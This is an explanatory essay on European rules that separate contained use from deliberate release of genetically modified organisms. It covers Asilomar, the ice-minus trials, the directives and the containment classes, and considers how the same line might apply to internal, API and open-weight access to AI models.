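# Contained use and deliberate release of genetically modified organisms as a model for regulating access to AI

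## Genetically modified organisms, AI models and why release got its own rules

European law sorts work with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into two categories, contained use and deliberate release. Contained use is work behind barriers, in a laboratory or a fermentation tank. Deliberate release means putting the organism into the environment on purpose without those barriers, whether for a field trial or as a product for sale. Each category has its own directive (a European law that member states must write into their national law). The same organism can move from one category to the other, and its owner then has to answer a new set of questions. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can keep a model to themselves, let outsiders use it remotely, or publish it for anyone to copy, and one set of rules may not suit all three.

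### Why a living thing is different

A GMO is a living thing, able to reproduce or pass on genes, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Biologists made early GMOs with recombinant DNA, a technique that dates from the start of the 1970s. A biologist uses bacterial enzymes to cut DNA from two sources, leaving ends that let the pieces join. One piece serves as a carrier and is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The biologist puts the joined molecule into a host cell, which divides and passes the new gene to its descendants. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) mentions that biologists had already moved genes from toads and fruit flies into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

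Regulators worry that released organisms will multiply. If a few bacterial cells find somewhere they can live, they may become billions, and closing the laboratory they came from does nothing to stop them. Spilled solvent, by contrast, spreads and thins out but never increases in amount, and a dangerous machine hurts people near it only until its owner cuts the power. The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court ruling on a crop experiment, quotes a 1976 warning from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States: "Subsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent." The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) later gave much the same reason for regulating release, noting that living organisms,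 in large or small amounts, may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects may be irreversible.

Because organisms reproduce, a small release can cause large harm, but that does not make such harm likely. The likelihood depends on the organism and the place. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that biologists of the 1970s already knew mutant organisms to be unusually weak. They did not know that DNA moves between species in nature fairly often.

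Much of biotechnology needs no permission for release because the organisms stay indoors. Drug makers, for example, grow recombinant bacteria in vats to produce human insulin, and only the insulin leaves the building. Baskin (1987), in *Testing The Future*, an eyewitness report on the first authorised releases of engineered microbes, contrasts such drugs with products that are themselves organisms, such as a microbe that kills insects or a crop that tolerates drought. These organisms have to be used outdoors to be of any use.

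### Weights, and three ways of giving access

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. To set the weights, a training program runs examples through the model, measures how far off its outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this very many times. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further, which may remove the developer's safeguards. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it.

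Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons because inspectors can track fissile material and missiles, whereas the end products of AI development are digital. Vermeer groups genetic engineering with nuclear weapons, as a technology with physical assets that authorities can control, which is a first reason to be careful with the analogy.

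A model is in internal use when only the organisation that developed it uses it. The developer holds the weights on its own or rented computers and can stop the model by ending the programs that run it.

An application programming interface (API) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. With API access, outsiders send questions to computers that the provider controls and get answers back, while the model's weights stay with the provider. The provider can refuse a customer, change the model overnight or withdraw it from everyone, but it cannot take back answers it has already sent.

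In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and everyone who downloads them has their own copy. The developer can delete its copy and take down the download page, but this doesn't affect copies already on other people's machines. Nobody can switch off every copy, because each holder can switch off only their own.

Theft complicates this order, because a thief who copies the file from a developer's servers ends the developer's control even though nobody decided to release the model. Organisms that escape from laboratories pose the same problem. Unlike a bacterium, however, a file stays where it is until a person or a program copies it.

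### Asilomar and the idea of containment

The legal split between containment and release grew out of a cancelled experiment. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to cancer, to DNA from *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the result back into *E. coli*. As Grace recounts, another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the plan after consulting colleagues. A much easier splicing method became available in 1973. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could review the situation, and they did.

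That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The National Institutes of Health counted 150 people there, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four attorneys. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with the strength of the containment matched to the estimated risk. Physical barriers included hoods, filters and rooms under negative pressure, so that air flows in and not out. They expected biological barriers to help most. These were bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory and DNA carriers that could not pass to other hosts.

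They sorted experiments into four levels and put off some altogether, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, because no containment then available seemed good enough. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench; at the highest, they entered through air locks and showered every time they left. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, voted against the organisers' document.

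Containment appealed to these scientists because they could not estimate the risk. Berg and colleagues conceded that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria fare outside the lab, and less about whether the added DNA would help or hinder their survival there. If a barrier keeps an organism in, nobody needs to know what it would do outside. That reasoning does not help someone who wants to spray a bacterium on a field, because the organism is then released on purpose.

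In June 1976 the NIH turned the idea into formal Guidelines, which were stricter and more detailed than Asilomar's and set laboratory containment levels from P1 to P4. They covered NIH-funded research, and scientists who broke them could lose their funding. The NIH also prohibited the release of modified organisms into the environment. According to the D.C. Circuit, the NIH director said that release was not yet feasible anyway, and that the agency could revisit the ban later as long as it considered the environmental impact.

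The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was candid about how much of this rested on judgement. In its statement that year, it gave two premises for its confidence: the barriers made escape highly improbable, and anything that did escape would do no serious harm. A deliberate release removes the barriers, so the case for safety depends entirely on the second premise, which was the one the Asilomar scientists had said they knew least about.

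### The dispute over ice-minus

In 1978 the NIH gave its director the power to waive the ban on release. The director suggested that clearer standards for waivers might follow, but none did, and the NIH began approving releases case by case. It approved a Stanford trial of altered corn in 1981 and a Cornell trial of tomato and tobacco plants in 1983. Practical difficulties stopped both trials before planting.

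The third approval went to Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley. Some bacteria that live on leaves, chiefly *Pseudomonas syringae*, make a protein that ice crystals form around, so plants carrying them suffer frost damage sooner. Lindow and Panopoulos deleted genetic material needed to make the protein and proposed to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping they would crowd out the natural kind. The NIH's advisory committee first backed the plan 7 to 5, with two abstentions, but the director held it back. After the scientists cut the test from six sites to one, the committee approved it 19 to 0.

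Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in September 1983, and a judge stopped the test on 18 May 1984, a week before its planned start. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order the next year but lifted a wider ban on approving other releases. The court objected mainly to how the NIH had handled the risk that the bacteria would spread. The committee had dealt with this in one sentence of its minutes, writing that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but that the numbers would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. That sentence came almost word for word from the scientists' own application. In the court's view, the NIH had admitted that the bacteria could travel but had failed to consider what they would do when they arrived.

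The judges ruled that the NIH had not studied environmental effects before acting, as a statute requires of federal agencies. They did not find the bacteria dangerous. Still, the failure fits the agency's history of overseeing laboratory work, where it is almost enough to show that very few organisms escape. In 1984, a House of Representatives subcommittee had concluded that the NIH committee lacked both the expertise and the jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards.

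Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, took its version of the experiment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides. In November 1985 the EPA (1985) approved a trial on a fifth of an acre of strawberries, surrounded by a 15-metre strip of bare soil, with sampling for up to a year or more. The agency relied on data indicating that the altered bacteria had no competitive advantage over natural ones on plants outside the plot, that few would drift there, and that they did not cause plant disease. The NIH minutes had contained almost nothing about how the organism would behave in the open. In March 1986 a federal court held that the permit complied with pesticide law, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

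Even with a lawful permit, the company could not start its field trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that the company failed to consult officials in Monterey County, where it planned to test the bacteria, and that the county's supervisors blocked the trial. The company had also put the bacteria into trees on a rooftop patio at its headquarters before it had permission for any outdoor test. The EPA fined it $13,000 for this and temporarily suspended the permit.

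The spraying took place on 24 April 1987 in Brentwood, California, and five days later Lindow planted potatoes coated with ice-minus at Tulelake. The Tulelake test was partly meant to measure how far the bacteria would migrate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Potatoes Planted in 2nd Test of Altered Bacteria*. Baskin reported that no problems had appeared by the end of the Brentwood test. The tests had been delayed for years, even though almost everyone considered the organism harmless. It was also an easy case because it was made by removing a gene, and an industry official told Baskin that the real milestone would be the first outdoor release of a microbe with a foreign gene.

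### Two directives

The United States regulated biotechnology products under existing laws instead of passing a new statute. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes the Coordinated Framework of 1986, which divided responsibility for these products among the EPA and two other agencies. A year later, the National Research Council concluded that recombinant organisms posed no unique risks and that reviewers should consider an organism's traits and where it would be released, rather than the technique used to produce it.

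The European Community wrote new law in two directives, both dated 23 April 1990. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) covered the contained use of modified micro-organisms, and Directive 90/220 covered the deliberate release of all modified organisms. The Council based the contained-use directive on the treaty's environmental powers. It based the release directive on the treaty's powers over the common market, because differing national rules would have obstructed trade in goods such as seeds and sprays. Directive 90/220 also linked the two stages through its "step by step" principle, under which a developer loosens containment only when the results so far show that it is safe to continue.

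The 1990 division between contained use and deliberate release remained when both directives were replaced. Directive 2001/18/EC replaced the release directive after a European Commission review found that it needed improvement; according to the recitals on EU Monitor, its scope and definitions were unclear. Directive 2009/41/EC replaced the contained-use directive and, as biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework* explains, combined it and its amendments into one act.

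Writers on AI have so far borrowed mostly from the earlier part of this history. Grace asked whether Asilomar offers hope for efforts to prepare for AI. Vermeer suggests that a model like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks, and uses the scientists' moratorium as the main example. That moratorium was a voluntary pause, whereas the directives draw a permanent legal line between containment and release. Nobody appears to have fully worked out how that line would apply to AI, so the comparison rests largely on inference from the directives and from how access to models works. At first sight, internal use resembles work in a laboratory, open weights resemble planting in a field, and API access resembles producing insulin in a vat. It remains to be settled whether the split fits AI models, and at which of these three forms of access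 containment would end and release begin.

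## Where the law draws the line between containment and release

The two European Union directives now in force distinguish contained use from deliberate release by whether specific containment measures are used. Article 2 of *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) defines contained use as any activity in which someone modifies micro-organisms, or cultures, stores, transports, destroys, disposes of or otherwise uses modified ones, provided that "specific containment measures are used to limit their contact with" the public and the environment and to give both a high level of safety. Article 2 of *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines deliberate release as any intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment for which "no specific containment measures are used" for the same purposes.

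The list of activities covers almost everything, so whether an activity counts as contained use depends on whether someone is taking measures to confine the organism.

### Measures and places

An organism's location matters little in deciding whether its use is contained. A sealed flask of modified bacteria in a van on a public road is still in contained use, because the directive lists transport among the activities it covers and the flask is a barrier. If a laboratory pours a live culture down the sink, that disposal falls outside the contained-use directive, and the release directive may apply instead. The Californian company that put ice-minus bacteria into trees on its roof would also have failed the European test, even though the roof was private property.

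Containment can involve more than physical barriers. The 1990 definition of release named physical barriers, alone or combined with chemical and biological ones. *Analysis of the applicability of the contained use legislation for clinical trials* (2006), a study by the consultancy Perseus for the European Commission, noted that the later wording mentions only "specific containment measures", which could cover more. *Contained use of GMOs*, from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, gives disinfectant as an example of a chemical barrier and a nutritional requirement as an example of a biological one. The biological barrier is the same idea as Asilomar's bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory.

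The barrier does not have to be perfect either. The measures must "limit" contact and give a "high" level of safety. Most of the hard cases arise because these are matters of degree, while every activity has to count as either contained use or deliberate release.

The distinction also depends on intention, so a leak does not turn a laboratory's work into a deliberate release. The contained-use directive treats an escape of modified microbes as an accident if it is significant and hazardous. Whoever is responsible must immediately tell the competent authority (the national body that oversees the work) what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity.

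For an AI model, the same test would depend on what stops the weights from getting out. A model on rented servers could be contained if the developer controls who can copy the weights, while one on the developer's own machines might not be if any employee could take it home on a drive. Theft of the weights would be an accident during contained use, so the inquiry afterwards would be about the developer's security and emergency plans, not whether it had a release permit.

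### Handing an organism to someone else

The release directive defines placing on the market as making a GMO available to third parties, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a university that gives modified seed to farmers is placing it on the market just as a company that sells it is. The EU AI Act also covers supply with or without payment, but only in the course of a commercial activity.

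The directive then excludes some transfers from the definition. A supplier may provide modified micro-organisms for contained use, which allows culture collections (libraries of living strains) to send samples to laboratories. It may provide other organisms, such as plants or mice, to people who will use them only under stringent containment based on the same principles. It may also supply organisms solely for an authorised field trial.

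Recipients in these transfers must still use the organism only for the permitted purpose, and a label or accompanying document must state that the product contains GMOs. A laboratory that receives a modified microbe also has its own duties under the contained-use directive, including a risk assessment and notification of its premises. But the law sets no limit on the number of recipients, so a strain held by five hundred laboratories can still be legally contained.

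For AI, this exclusion is the most useful part of the definitions because it distinguishes sharing weights with chosen recipients from publishing them. Under an equivalent rule, a developer could send its weights to a cloud company, a government testing body or a hospital with locked-down servers without this counting as a release, as long as each recipient kept the weights contained. A public download page has no barrier, and a licence that merely forbids copying would probably not be enough, because recipients could break it.

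The analogy is weaker when it comes to the number of recipients. An escaped laboratory strain usually has to survive outdoors before it can do much harm, whereas a leaked copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Each additional recipient adds another chance of an irreversible leak, so an AI version of the exclusion might need to cap the number of recipients or require stricter security as that number grows.

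Consent to place a modified micro-organism on the market also exempts it from the contained-use directive, as long as its users keep to any conditions attached to the consent.

### Plants under glass

The contained-use directive applies only to micro-organisms, a term that includes viruses and plant and animal cells in culture but not whole plants. A biologist who modifies tomato cells in a dish is therefore covered by the directive, but only until the cells have grown into a plant. The release directive does cover plants, but growing them counts as a release only if no specific containment measures are used, so neither directive covers growing modified tomatoes in a well-sealed glasshouse.

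National law mostly fills the gap. Ireland has extended its contained-use rules to cover modified plants and animals. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)75* (2023), a report on national experience from 2019 to 2021, indicates that all but seven of the reporting countries had done the same. Norway raised a related question about which rules should apply at different stages of an animal's development.

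Whether a glasshouse amounts to containment depends on the plant inside. Open roof vents may not matter for lettuce harvested before it flowers, but they do matter for maize, which sheds pollen into the wind. A seed small enough to be carried out on a boot needs different precautions from a potato tuber. Containment is harder to judge for outdoor cages of mosquitoes with gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. An AI developer would have to be just as specific about the routes by which a model could affect the outside world. A server from which nobody can copy the weights may still let the model act on other people's computers through an internet connection.

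### Patients who go home

Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. The patient may shed some of the virus, for instance in saliva or urine, and eventually leaves the hospital. Perseus gathered information on about 430 trials of gene therapies and other GMO medicines. National authorities had handled 13% of the trials as deliberate releases and most as contained use. In the contained-use trials, the containment facility was the hospital or, for veterinary trials, the animal housing.

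The authorities disagreed about which facts decide whether a trial is contained use or a release. Perseus found that the deciding factor was generally biological: where the organism goes in the body, how long it survives and whether the patient sheds it. Some authorities held that a patient's freedom to leave was enough to make the trial a release.

The text gives some support to both readings. A sponsor (the company or institution that runs the trial) may choose a virus that cannot replicate and keep the patient in hospital until tests find no shedding. Both measures limit contact. But once the patient leaves hospital, nobody applies any further measure, and a body that happens to retain a virus is not obviously something the sponsor "uses". The biological reading seems better where the sponsor has checked for shedding. If the virus can replicate and pass to the patient's family, it is hard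 to see what the containment measure would be.

Perseus doubted that lawmakers could clarify this middle ground by redrafting the definition, unless the new one was very detailed. The European Commission (2019) advised that a human trial of a GMO medicine may fall under the release directive, the contained-use directive or both, and the European Commission (2020) acknowledged that member states still had no common approach. In the Commission's 2023 report, Germany and the Netherlands were among six countries that recorded such trials as outside their contained-use rules, while Belgium and Italy had authorised dozens of GMO medicines under theirs. Bulgaria, Italy and Sweden reported trouble telling the two categories apart.

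The classification changes what the sponsor has to do, as the directives and Perseus's comparison of them make clear:

| | Contained use | Experimental release |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Notification; prior consent only for the higher risk classes | Written consent every time |
| Waiting time | From none to 90 days, depending on risk class and premises | Up to 90 days, plus up to 30 for public consultation |
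| One application covers | A type of activity, possibly several experiments over a long period | Usually a single trial, with limited grouping |
| Public consultation | If the member state considers it appropriate | Required |
| Afterwards | Periodic review of the risk assessment | Report to the authority on the results |

For both contained use and deliberate release, the review period pauses while the authority waits for more information. Authorities and others told Perseus that a release dossier needs more data than a contained use dossier. The release directive does not allow the location or the risk assessment to stay confidential, and this publicity can be awkward for a hospital. Contained use has detailed physical requirements, some of which make little sense on a hospital ward.

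The uncertainty itself causes problems for sponsors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) gave them a single application for clinical trials but left both GMO directives in force. In *Clinical trial applications for investigational medicinal products*, Beattie, Lambot and colleagues (2024) surveyed companies about the result. Respondents described differing interpretations and unpredictable timetables, and indicated that some sponsors had looked to the United States, Canada and Australia instead. The companies have an interest in lighter rules, but their complaint about differing interpretations matches what the governments themselves reported.

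During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union exempted trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines from prior environmental risk assessment and consent under either directive. Manufacturing stayed under the ordinary rules, and sponsors still had to minimise foreseeable environmental harm. Under time pressure, lawmakers found it easier to suspend both sets of requirements than to settle which one applied. A more lasting change may be close. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved the wider medicines reform on 25 November 2026, and the legislative tracker BILL says the reform includes an adjustment to how GMO trials relate to the two directives.

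The case of the patient who goes home has a parallel in AI. A developer can put a model on customers' phones with the weights encrypted, so that the file leaves the developer's premises but, if the protection works, nobody can read or copy it. One regulator might call this containment because the encryption is strong, while another might call it release because the file is on a million phones. A law that borrowed the European definition without further guidance would probably produce the same split.

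### Other legal systems

Australian law separates containment from release by where the organism is put, while European law does so by the measures used to contain it. Australia's Gene Technology Act, as passed in 2000, covers "dealings" with GMOs, such as making, growing, importing or transporting them, and divides licences according to whether the dealing involves intentional release. A release is intentional if someone deliberately puts the organism into the open environment, whether or not there are provisions to limit its spread or persistence. A field trial with bird netting and a wide buffer strip is therefore still a release, although those measures affect the conditions of the licence. Under the European wording, an applicant could argue that these are specific containment measures, but European authorities treat field trials as releases in practice.

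The United States has no single line. The NIH Guidelines, which bind institutions that take NIH money, cover laboratories and greenhouses with modified plants. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), under rules that date from 1987, defines release as use outside the physical confinement of a laboratory, contained greenhouse, fermenter or similar structure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies a similar rule to microbes under its chemicals law. Qualifying research needs no advance review if it stays inside a building or vessel with features that restrict escape, while an outdoor test generally needs an application. Both agencies define release by enclosure, so putting a bacterium in soil counts as release even if the bacterium is too weakened to survive there.

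The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on moving living modified organisms between countries, combines the two approaches. Contained use must take place both within a facility or other physical structure and under specific measures that effectively limit the organism's contact with the outside environment and its impact there. The importing country must give its informed agreement before the first shipment of an organism meant for introduction into the environment, but a shipment for contained use can skip this procedure if the work will follow that country's own standards. This exemption resembles the European exclusion for transfers to third parties, applied across borders. Commodities such as grain for food, feed or processing have a separate, lighter procedure, even though the grain might grow if planted. Neither the United States nor Australia is a party to the protocol.

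A test based on physical enclosure would work poorly for AI, because nearly every model is kept in a locked building, including models whose weights anyone can download. The barriers that matter are access controls, encryption and limits on network traffic, and the European wording is broad enough to cover them.

### What brings an organism under the rules at all

These rules apply only to organisms the law covers. In Europe, coverage depends mainly on the technique used to alter the organism's genes. The definition of a GMO excludes changes that occur naturally through mating or recombination, and annexes to the directives list which techniques count as modification and which do not. The release directive exempts some older methods on the ground that they have a long safety record. One is mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful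 ones. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption does not cover newer methods of mutagenesis. Two plants with the same mutation can therefore have different legal status, depending on how the mutation was produced.

In Canada, a novel trait triggers regulatory review, whatever method produced the plant. A herbicide-tolerant wheat bred with chemical mutagenesis therefore needs an environmental safety assessment there, while the European directive exempts it.

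With a technique-based trigger, people know whether the rules apply before the organism exists, without having to predict what it will do. But technique is a poor guide to danger, and the lists of techniques go out of date. In the Commission's 2023 report, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Finland wanted the definitions updated, Germany described operators who were no longer sure what a GMO was, and Finland suggested comparing technology-based with trait-based regulation. Developers can also avoid the rules by using a different technique. USDA's older rules covered a plant only if its maker had used material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium that many laboratories use to insert genes. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass because the company Scotts had made it with a gene gun and no plant-pest DNA.

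A trait-based trigger follows the possible harm more closely. But somebody has to identify the trait and decide whether it is novel, and a side effect that nobody looked for will not trigger a review.

Europe is moving towards a mix of technique-based and trait-based rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that split plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, into two categories, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with changes that conventional breeding could achieve will be treated much like ordinary crops, while plants with more extensive changes stay under the GMO rules, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. The deal that negotiators reached in December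 2025 also excluded plants from the lighter category on the basis of one trait, herbicide tolerance.

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026) accompanies a proposal to amend the release directive and add a fast track for micro-organisms classed as low risk. Save Our Seeds, a campaign group that opposes the change, reports in *GM microbes* (2026) that the Parliament voted in November to narrow the range of microbes that would qualify. Negotiations on the final text are due to start on 7 December.

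AI regulators can likewise base their rules on either the amount of computing used to train a model or what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Several developers base their own safety policies on measured capabilities instead, such as whether a model gives a novice serious help with making a biological weapon.

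Compute is probably a better proxy than a gene-editing technique, because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, whereas the use of a gene gun reveals almost nothing about the plant. But a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, which is far below the European threshold, and its abilities would be the same. A developer can also stop just short of the threshold, much as Scotts avoided plant-pest DNA.

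Capability tests avoid both problems, but they cover only the abilities that testers thought to look for, and the results depend on how much effort testers put into drawing those abilities out. They also come after at least some of the training, when the model already exists and somebody could steal it. That is a reason to base the start of containment duties on compute, which a developer can estimate before training, and to base the decision on release on measured capabilities. The GMO directives work roughly like this. An organism falls under the rules because of the technique used to make it, and whether anyone may release it depends on a case-by-case assessment of the organism and its surroundings.

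## How contained use is classified and permitted

Under the European Union's contained-use directive, the user (the person or organisation responsible for the work) makes the first assessment of the risks of working with genetically modified microbes and assigns the work to one of four classes. The class determines which barriers the laboratory needs and whether it must have official consent before starting. The competent authority can overrule the user's classification, although for the lowest-risk work it may see only a summary of the assessment.

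### From risk assessment to class

The assessment covers disease in people, including allergy and poisoning, and disease in animals or plants. It also covers harm that could result if a disease cannot be treated or prevented, if the organism establishes itself or spreads in the environment, or if the inserted gene passes naturally to other organisms. The user first checks the recipient, the vector and the inserted gene for anything that could cause these harms. The recipient is the microbe that takes up the new gene, and the vector is the piece of DNA or the virus that carries the gene in. The inserted gene may code for something harmful, such as a toxin. The user then examines the finished organism and judges how severe and how likely each harm would be.

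Published lists under European worker-protection law sort natural microbes into four risk groups by the harm they can do to a healthy adult. The user can take the group of the recipient, or parent microbe, as a provisional class and then adjust it for the planned work. Growing a microbe in large volumes, injecting it into animals or using equipment that produces aerosols (fine airborne droplets) can raise the risk, and so can the presence of a vulnerable species nearby. The class therefore applies to the activity rather than the organism, so the same strain could be in class 2 in one lab and class 3 in another where someone is making aerosols of it.

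Class 1 covers activities of no or negligible risk, class 2 low risk, class 3 moderate risk and class 4 high risk. These definitions are partly circular, because the directive describes a low-risk activity as one for which level 2 containment is appropriate. It gives a fuller test only for class 1, where the recipient must be unlikely to cause disease, the vector and the inserted gene must not change that, and the finished organism must be unlikely to cause disease or harm the environment. For the other classes, users depend on the lists of natural pathogens and on official guidance notes, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision 2000/608/EC* (2000) requires them to use in the assessment.

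If the right class is in doubt, the user must apply the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for milder ones. A laboratory that knows little about its organism therefore has to use extra barriers, which gives it a reason to find out more. German law sets a similar default for gene drives. According to the European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023), work with gene-drive organisms in Germany starts in class 3, and the authority can reclassify it after evaluating the risk.

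The directive also has an annex for microbes so safe that contained work with them needs no oversight. To qualify, a microbe must have a verified identity and documented evidence of safety, and must do no harm even if a large amount escapes. The list was empty when lawmakers adopted the directive in 2009. Slovenia later suggested reducing paperwork by adding safe organisms to the list, and repeated the suggestion in the next reporting period.

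### Permission and waiting times

The user has to notify the authority before using any premises for contained work for the first time. After that, the procedure depends on the class:

| Class | First work of that class on the premises | Later work of that class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can start once the user has notified the premises | No new notification; the user keeps a record of each assessment |
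| 2 | Can start 45 days after notification if the authority does not object, or earlier if it agrees | Can start as soon as the user has notified it |
| 3 and 4 | Needs written consent, which can take up to 90 days | Needs written consent, which can take up to 45 days |

If a laboratory with consent for class 3 work wants to move up to class 4, the 90-day limit applies again. Premises already cleared for a higher class can start class 2 work at once.

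A class 2 project can go ahead if the authority does not respond, but a class 3 project cannot. The European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026), the latest summary of national reports, describes the first class 2 use as needing prior consent, but the directive itself lets the work begin after 45 days without a response. A user can request formal authorisation for later class 2 work, and the authority then has 45 days to decide.

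If the authority does not respond by its deadline, a class 2 project may start before anyone has properly checked it, whereas a laboratory planning class 3 or 4 work has to wait. The European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2021), which covers 2014 to 2018, records that eleven countries missed some deadlines. Most of them were late with fewer than 15% of notifications, but Slovenia and France were each late with half for part of the period. Several countries still reported delays from understaffing in 2022 to 2024.

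An authority can take longer than 90 calendar days and still meet its deadline, because time spent waiting for requested information or holding a public consultation doesn't count. National law can add more time. In Flanders, a laboratory also needs an environmental permit, which can take up to six months, and the authority can approve the contained use only after granting that permit.

The authority receives a summary of the risk assessment for class 2 work and a full copy for classes 3 and 4. It reviews the assessment, the class and, where appropriate, the barriers, waste handling and emergency arrangements. It can change the class, attach conditions, set a time limit or stop work that has already begun.

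Users can ask for some of what they submit to stay confidential, but not the location, the class, the containment measures or the foreseeable effects of the organism. Publishing where dangerous microbes are kept can create a risk of misuse, so Belgium recently changed the information it publishes about permits.

### Two bacteria with the same gene

Suppose a new laboratory wants to put the gene for green fluorescent protein, a harmless jellyfish protein that glows under blue light, into two bacteria. One is a disabled strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly outside the laboratory. The other is *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis, spreads through the air and belongs to the third of the four risk groups.

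The gene makes neither bacterium more dangerous, so the class depends on the recipient. The *E. coli* work is in class 1. It is so common that the guidance from SACGM, a British scientific advisory committee on genetic modification, has a separate chapter on routine work with attenuated *E. coli*. The tuberculosis work is in class 3 because the unmodified bacterium is already dangerous.

| | Disabled *E. coli*, class 1 | *M. tuberculosis*, class 3 |
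|---|---|---|
| Documents | Names and training of those in charge; description of the premises and the work; summary of the risk assessment; waste arrangements | Premises notification, plus details of the organism, vector and gene; culture volumes; layout; barriers and waste; accident prevention; full risk assessment |
| Wait in new premises | None in the directive | Up to 90 days |
| Wait for a second project | None | Up to 45 days |
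| Room | Ordinary laboratory with an easily cleaned bench | Separate from other areas, sealable for fumigation, under negative pressure, with filtered exhaust air |
| Equipment | Autoclave (steam steriliser) on the site | Safety cabinet, and an autoclave in the laboratory suite |
| Staff | Suitable protective clothing | Protective clothing and gloves; restricted access; biohazard sign |
| Waste | Killing the bacteria before disposal is optional | Killing the bacteria is compulsory |

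In both projects, nobody may eat, drink or smoke in the work area or draw liquid into a pipette by mouth, and disinfectant must be at hand for spills.

Class 3 work can go ahead without an airlock or a shower if the risk assessment supports that. If the class 3 microbe does not spread through the air, the laboratory can also do without negative pressure and the exhaust filter. Class 4 work needs an airlock and a shower, along with filtered incoming air, a complete change of clothes on entry and exit, and an autoclave inside the laboratory with a door at each end. With the authority's agreement, a user can sometimes leave out a measure or combine measures from two levels.

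The *E. coli* project would no longer qualify as class 1 if a biologist replaced the fluorescent gene with one for a dangerous toxin. The laboratory would then need to reassess the work and send a new notification. Class 1 users decide for themselves whether their work still qualifies, and no official reviews each project, so a mistake may go unnoticed until an inspector reads the records.

### Duties after the work begins

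The user must review the assessment and the barriers periodically, though the directive sets no interval. The user must review them immediately if the barriers are no longer adequate, the class is wrong, or new scientific knowledge casts doubt on the assessment. If the user learns something that could significantly change the risk, they must tell the authority as soon as possible. The authority can also suspend or end the work based on information it obtains itself.

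An emergency plan must exist before work starts if a failure of the barriers could seriously endanger the environment or people outside the premises. Bodies that an accident could affect must receive information about the plan without having to ask, and the public must have access to that information too. In Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021), the prefect, the mayor and the presidents of the region and province have 60 days to draw up a plan, and the mayor must make sure that people at risk know what to do.

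Once the user reports an accident, meaning a significant and hazardous escape, the national authorities must alert any other member state it could affect. They must also send the Commission an analysis of what happened and how well the response worked. The Commission keeps a register of accidents and their causes, so a laboratory in one country can in principle learn from a failure in another.

### Strains that cannot live outside

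In biological containment, the barrier is part of the organism. The simplest method is to remove a gene that the microbe needs to make an essential nutrient, so that it grows only where someone supplies that nutrient. After Asilomar, American biologists built a strain of *E. coli* that could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall. Without the acid, the cells burst as they tried to grow.

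A kill switch makes a microbe destroy itself if it escapes the laboratory. Biologists add a gene for a toxin and a control that keeps the gene off while a particular chemical, supplied by the laboratory, is present. In an escaped cell, the chemical runs low, the gene switches on and the toxin kills the cell.

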